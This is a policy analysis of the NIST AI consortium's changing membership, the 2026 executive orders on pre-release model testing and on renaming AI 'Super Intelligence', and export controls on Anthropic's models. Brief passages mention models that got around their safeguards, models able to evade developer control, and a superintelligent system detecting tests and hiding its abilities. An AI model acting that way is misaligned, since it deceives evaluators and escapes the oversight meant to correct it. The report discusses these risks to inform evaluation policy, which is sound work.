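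NIST (2024) published the first list in February 2024, with 225 entries. Humane Intelligence appears twice, and the University of Oklahoma and the University at Buffalo each have two entries for different institutes, so the list has 222 distinct members. Of these, 133 are still on the October 2026 list and 89 are not. The October 2026 list also has 54 members that were not on the first.

The list does not show whether the 2026 invitation has brought in any new members, because all 54 of those organizations could have joined earlier. The consortium grew from 222 to more than 290 members during 2024, so at least 68 joined after the first list and before applications closed.

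An organization's absence from the list is also weak evidence, since it may only mean that the organization has not signed the amendment yet. NIST does not explain how it decides which names to list. Some entries give two versions of a name, such as "Anthropic / Anthropic PBC", as if someone had combined an old list with the legal names on new paperwork. This is consistent with the list being based on signed amendments, but does not prove it.

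### Who is missing and who is new

The table covers the sectors where the comparison is most informative. It leaves out many consultancies, software companies and trade associations.

| Sector | On both lists | February 2024 only | October 2026 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI | Allen Institute for AI, Databricks, EleutherAI, Hugging Face, Stability AI | ElevenLabs, SpaceXAI |
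| AI safety and model testing | Apollo Research, Center for AI Safety, Centre for the Governance of AI, FAR AI, METR, Redwood Research, SaferAI | CivAI, Humane Intelligence, SecureBio | ALTER, Future of Life Institute, Gray Swan, Irregular, Vals AI |
| Rights, privacy and labor groups | Center for Democracy and Technology, Future of Privacy Forum, Hispanic Tech and Telecommunications Partnership, National Fair Housing Alliance, Queer in AI | AFL-CIO Technology Institute, Data & Society, Electronic Privacy Information Center, Leadership Conference Education Fund, Taraaz, UnidosUS | Black in AI, World Privacy Forum |
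| Banks and other financial companies | Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard, Regions Bank, Vanguard | Bank of America, U.S. Bank, Visa, Wells Fargo, Wintrust | None |
| Large defense and aerospace contractors | Northrop Grumman | Booz Allen Hamilton, SAIC | Boeing, GE Aerospace, General Dynamics, Lockheed Martin, RTX |
| Universities | 28, including Carnegie Mellon and MIT | 8, including New York University, Princeton and Stanford | 13, including Berkeley, Pennsylvania and Virginia |
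| Government bodies | Kansas | California, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency |

The October list has 12 groups that work mainly on AI safety or model testing, compared with 10 on the first list. The seven in the second column were there at the start. The other five are new, though all of them may have joined while "safety" was still in the consortium's name. One of the new members is the Future of Life Institute, best known for calling in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models. TechRepublic had called its absence from the first list "an interesting omission". Membership requires little of these groups beyond staff time and some limits on what they can say, and staying away would leave the test methods to others.

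The main American developers also remain, and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is on the new list. The developers no longer listed are associated with open models, which anyone can download. The Allen Institute, EleutherAI and Stability AI are known for such models, and Hugging Face distributes them. Common Crawl, which collects web text that many developers train on, is also missing. Meta and NVIDIA have released open models too and are still listed, so NIST has not lost this kind of expertise entirely.

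Universities are the largest group to have grown, from 36 to 41. They may find the paperwork easier than others do because they regularly sign research agreements. The growth in large defense and aerospace contractors, from three to six, changes the character of the membership most.

Politics does not clearly explain the losses. NIST stopped asking for expertise in fairness, and six of the 11 rights, privacy and labor groups are no longer listed. But five of the 10 financial companies are gone too, including Visa, which had no obvious reason to object to the new direction. With numbers this small, the two rates are practically the same.

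A political explanation is somewhat more plausible for organizations that audit algorithms or promote responsible AI. BABL AI, EqualAI, ForHumanity, Humane Intelligence, O'Neil Risk Consulting and the Responsible AI Institute are all missing, while Credo AI and Trustible, which sell software for managing AI risks, remain. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society is also missing, and NIST no longer asks for knowledge of how people work with AI. Any of these organizations may have left because NIST had stopped asking for what they do, but they could have dropped off the list without objecting to anything.

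Some absences may have more ordinary explanations. Only members with active agreements received an amendment, so some of the missing organizations may have let theirs lapse during the quiet period in 2025. Others may be waiting for NIST to correct a name. A few no longer exist as separate organizations. Cisco bought the security company Robust Intelligence in 2024, and Deloitte bought the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Both buyers are still members. If the main cause is slow paperwork rather than a decision to leave, many of the missing names should return over the next few updates.

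### Whether the members suit the task groups

The October list fits some of the six task groups better than others. BENGAL, the program on language models for intelligence analysis, has five lead organizations, and three of them are members: Carnegie Mellon, IBM and the University of Pennsylvania. A fourth, the University of Southern California, was on the 2024 list but is not on the October one. If the consortium's task group works with BENGAL, it will probably do so through the three members.

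The annotation group could benefit from Prolific, a company on the new list that recruits people for research studies. The documentation group would be better off if Hugging Face were a member. NIST's researchers can study Hugging Face's site without its membership, but they cannot make the company adopt a template.

For chemical and biological security, the list includes RAND and Twist Bioscience, which makes synthetic DNA. SecureBio's absence would be a real loss to that group, but SecureBio has a separate research agreement with CAISI, so it could be working with the government as much as before.

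Few members come from the industries that NIST added to the consortium's scope. Agriculture has Deere, which makes tractors, and Beck's, which sells seed, and both joined in 2024. In energy, the utility PG&E is on the new list, but BP is no longer listed. Healthcare has more members, including Kaiser, Merck and the insurer Highmark, but it has lost the Cleveland Clinic, Pfizer and Boston Scientific. The consortium is now planning a study of how much time AI saves nurses, which would need hospitals, but it has fewer hospital members than it did before.

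## The presidential orders of June and September 2026

In June, four days after NIST published its notice about the consortium, President Trump asked AI developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. In September he told federal agencies to stop calling the technology artificial intelligence. The June order covers the kind of testing many people associate with the word "safety", but gives the consortium no role in that testing. The September order concerns only wording and has already led to changes on the consortium's web pages.

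### Access to models before release

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Most of the order is about defending computer networks. It gave agencies 30 days to strengthen their own systems, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, and to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry would coordinate the search for software flaws.

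The part about AI models gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design a voluntary procedure. It would work roughly like this:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The government measures the model's hacking abilities on classified benchmarks, and the NSA's director decides whether it is over the threshold.
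3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners" who get the model early, so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to these partners, not the public release, so the government could have a model more than a month before ordinary customers do. The period could also be only two days, because 30 days is the maximum.

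Only cyber abilities count toward the threshold. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could guide a beginner through making a toxin would not be covered, and neither would one that was good at evading its developers' control. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a July briefing for Congress, points out other possible gaps. Major developers might decline to take part, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The order also came without new money, and the government's collection of sensitive details about models could attract hackers.

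Setting the threshold is a hard measurement problem. Suppose the NSA decides to cover any model that can solve 60% of tasks like the 100 in its benchmark, and a new model solves 57. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.57 × 0.43 / 100), or 9.7 points, so the model's true rate could easily be above 60%. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 1,050 tasks. The number of attempts matters even more. A model with a 30% chance of solving each task scores about 30% on one try, but about 83% (1 − 0.7⁵) if testers count the best of five independent tries. Because the benchmark is classified, outsiders can't check which scoring rule the NSA uses.

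### What CAISI and the consortium do in this testing

The order mentions neither CAISI nor the consortium. Trump told the three lead agencies to consult several officials on how to design the procedure, including the commerce secretary "through" NIST's director. He also listed officials for the NSA's director to consult on whether a model is covered, but NIST's director is not among them.

CAISI may still have more influence than this suggests. It already tested models before release under its own agreements. NIST's director, whom the lead agencies consult, had been its acting head since July. The three senior officials due to move to the White House were to report to two people whom the NSA's director must consult about covered models.

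The consortium seems to have no role. There are good reasons to keep it out of individual tests, since its members include the companies whose models the NSA would examine, their competitors and several foreign organizations, and few members could see classified benchmarks. CISA is on the October 2026 list of members, but its membership does not give the consortium a part in CISA's other work. The notice of 29 May allowed for separate, vetted groups on national security research. These would be the natural way to involve the consortium, but there is no public sign that NIST has used them for this.

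The consortium could help with methods, though, such as deciding how many tasks a test needs or how many tries a model should get. These questions are not secret, and if the consortium's members agreed on answers, the NSA could adopt them without revealing which tasks it uses.

### The national security memorandum

A few days after the order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which covers the military's and intelligence agencies' own use of AI. The Congressional Research Service dates it 5 June, while *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026), an Arms Control Association article, gives 6 June. The memorandum replaced a Biden one on the same subject and directs agencies to adopt the best models faster and buy from several vendors. Agencies must also help protect frontier models and data centers from foreign adversaries, according to *Trump memo pushes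 national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

The memorandum requires that systems be "robust, steerable, controllable", according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. It also calls for "rigorous" testing, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV). The consortium has a TEVV task group, and a TEVV standard could help a defense agency decide what counts as rigorous. But the draft standard was still an outline at the end of July, so the agencies will have had to start without it.

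Control of AI is therefore a stated requirement for the military, although the consortium's published focus areas do not mention it. "Controllable" may mean something narrower here than it does to AI safety researchers. The memorandum also requires any company to get approval before disabling or altering a system that the armed forces depend on, so at least part of the concern is that a vendor, rather than the AI, might take control away from a commander.

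### Export controls on Anthropic's models

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic could offer them again from 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) gives this account, but the Congressional Research Service mentions only one model, which had shown advanced cyber capabilities.

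Export controls let the department restrict which technology reaches foreigners. A company that sells access to a model over the internet may struggle to exclude every foreign user, so an export rule can in practice make the model unavailable to everyone.

The withdrawal probably didn't violate the order, though it looks inconsistent with it. Trump wrote that nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That wording doesn't remove any existing power to license models, and a later clause preserves agencies' authority under other laws. Commerce could therefore use export law to do what the order did not authorize.

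NIST and CAISI are also part of the Commerce Department. A developer that shares an unreleased model with CAISI for a voluntary test is therefore dealing with the same department that can have the model withdrawn. This might make the developer more willing to cooperate, or more careful about what it reveals.

### Whether policy became more cautious

The administration describes the June order as a continuation of its earlier policy. The White House fact sheet from the day of the signing, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, contrasts Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" with the administration's cooperation with industry and repeats that the order authorizes no licensing.

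Klare disagrees and sees the order and the memorandum as a turn to a "more cautious, custodial stance". He attributes it partly to advanced models that had got around their safeguards, and partly to two events involving Anthropic. One was the company's announcement that its Claude Mythos model was very good at finding software flaws, which meant it could also help hackers. The other was a contract dispute in February, when Anthropic insisted that the Pentagon not use Claude to run autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by declaring the company a "supply chain risk".

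The Mythos announcement supports his argument better than the dispute does. The order's benchmarks and early access are a cautious response to a model with dangerous capabilities. After the dispute, the government's caution was about contractors. It gave itself the power to drop suppliers whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policy, which makes it harder for a company to limit what the military does with AI. The memorandum's ban on unlawful surveillance restrains the government, but such surveillance was already illegal.

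The Congressional Research Service reads the order as broadly continuing the existing approach of voluntary tests and partnerships, while shifting attention from safety to security. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, called parts of it "a rehash" of proposals from Biden's 2023 order, according to Eastern Mirror's *Donald Trump signs AI order to boost cyber defence*. The two orders have similarities, but Biden's required developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their safety tests, while Trump's only asked them to.

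Lawfare argues that the United States now has a licensing system in practice. It cites the withdrawal of Anthropic's models and OpenAI's decision to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare is right about the incentives, because a company that knows Commerce can have its model withdrawn will want approval first, whatever the order calls the procedure.

However, two cases hardly amount to a system, and "licensing" usually implies published criteria and a way to appeal, neither of which developers seem to have here. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) reported that the administration would not disclose details of the framework. A developer that can't find out which results would get its model blocked is in some ways worse off than a license applicant.

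### How AI became "Super Intelligence"

Trump announced the name change at the United Nations on 22 September. *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026) quotes him complaining that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". In the same speech he dismissed warnings that AI might kill people and promised to encourage the technology, "not rein it in". These remarks fit poorly with the idea that he had become more cautious in June.

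He had also polled his followers on social media. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that 65% of more than 50,000 votes favored "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence". But Walker found that "superior" had won at least one of the polls.

Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), on 29 September. The pages he posted online also carried the signatures of six technology executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, all of which are members of the consortium. The White House presented an accord with the industry at the same time. The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

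The order, as quoted on NIST's computer security website, gives "Super Intelligence" and "SI" the same meaning that section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code gives artificial intelligence. That section, from the National AI Initiative Act, covers machine-based systems that pursue objectives set by people and "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments", a definition broad enough to include spam filters.

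Agencies must use the new term in letters, websites, reports, policy papers and other non-statutory documents, as far as the law permits. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, lists what stays the same: statutes and existing regulations, presidential actions, contracts, grants and technical documents. Only Congress can change the statutory term. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of SI and any changes to existing laws.

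### Compliance and resistance

Some agencies complied quickly. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) reported in *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* that a State Department cable extended the rule to emails, speeches and official titles, but not to legal language or historical records. Dinner (2026) reported in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* that senior NASA officials pushed to speed up the changes and employees raised concerns.

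The day after the signing, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government called it. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, also quotes Representative Ted Lieu of California, who expects Congress to go on using "AI". Lieu would reserve "SI" for a frontier language model that had reached, or nearly reached, the "high bar" of superintelligence. Trump has called people who still use the old term "the enemy".

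Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, reported that some experts consider "super intelligence" (SI) more aspirational than accurate. Hendrix collected jokes about officials who correct reporters in public, including one that called SI the president's "preferred computer pronoun".

Agencies have so far used both "super intelligence" and "AI." Giella found a State Department page that introduces an initiative as an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. In an Energy Department announcement about super intelligence for science, six of the 12 listed projects had "AI" in their names. This is roughly what one would expect when an order changes an agency's vocabulary but not its project names.

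### The consortium's pages

NIST began by changing the title of its main AI page to *Super intelligence* the day after the signing. The page now describes the agency's hope that companies will "trust, adopt and export American SI". It also offers guidelines for "trustworthy and responsible super intelligence technologies", although NIST had removed "trustworthy" and "responsible" from the consortium's purpose in May.

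On 20 October NIST updated the page where organizations apply to the consortium. It now invites them to help build "a measurement science for super intelligence", and the list of useful expertise includes "Super Intelligence Metrology" and "Super Intelligence Governance". But the page is still titled "Submit a Letter of Interest to Join the NIST AI Consortium", and NIST still asks applicants on the form what "AI expertise" they would bring.

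The list contains the same skills as before under a different label, apparently because someone replaced one term with the other. An applicant who audits loan software can ignore the new wording and apply as before. Nothing on the page suggests that NIST now wants only experts on the most advanced systems, although a newcomer could easily think so.

As of early December 2026, the consortium's official name was still the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, and NIST does not appear to have published a notice renaming it again. NIST's super intelligence page shows that the agency did rename CAISI, so it was willing to change the names of organizations. But the same page still uses "AI" in the names of two partnerships, the AI Economic Security Centers for manufacturing and for critical infrastructure.

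NIST has not explained the difference, but paperwork is one likely reason. CAISI is part of NIST, but the consortium consists of agreements with outside organizations, and the order exempts existing contracts. Another formal renaming might require a third round of amendments to those agreements in two years, just after NIST had asked every active member to sign an amendment. NIST may also be waiting to see whether Congress adopts the term.

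### Why the word matters for measurement

Researchers already used "superintelligence" to mean something else, typically a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Many definitions require it to surpass the best human minds in nearly every field. Researchers usually write it as one word, whereas Trump's term is two, but they sound the same when spoken. Walker could not establish whether Trump meant to invoke the existing idea.

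| System | "Super Intelligence" under the order | "Superintelligence" in research |
|---|---|---|
| A spam filter | Yes | No |
| Software that sorts emergency patients by urgency | Yes | No |
| A leading chatbot of late 2026 | Yes | Not by the usual definition |
| A system better than the best people at nearly everything | Yes | Yes |

Measurement science depends on people agreeing about what they are measuring. If NIST reports that a test of SI found few serious errors, one reader may think of patient-sorting software and another of a machine smarter than any scientist. The same confusion could affect legislation. Senator Bernie Sanders has called on Congress to ban superintelligence, and such a ban would cover spam filters if the term were read as the executive branch uses it.

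Measuring superintelligence in the researchers' sense would also require different methods. Most evaluations compare a model's answers with those of experts. If 3% of the experts' answers are wrong, a system that makes no mistakes scores 97%, below the 100% scored by a system that repeats all the experts' mistakes. A superintelligent system might also detect that it is being tested and hide some of its abilities. The consortium is well suited to work on these problems because its members include METR, Apollo Research and the main AI developers. However, none of its six task groups is devoted to them, and nothing in NIST's use of the term suggests that any will be. The government would also need a different term to discuss superintelligence in the researchers' sense.

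The evaluation work has continued. On 24 November NIST asked for comments on a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about what researchers had been calling AI uplift. The draft is numbered SP 2400-801, whereas CAISI's earlier evaluation guidelines were in the "NIST AI 800" series, so a reader who looks only for the old label could miss it.

The order is likely to cause more trouble for standards than for web pages. Wiley warns that federal terms may diverge from those in international standards and state laws, and Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, expects organizations to have to manage two vocabularies for the same systems. The TEVV draft is meant for an American standards committee and then an international one, both of which use the term "artificial intelligence". NIST's earlier outline is exempt from the order, but a new draft would presumably not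 be. If NIST follows the order in that draft, the American committee will have to change the term back to "artificial intelligence".
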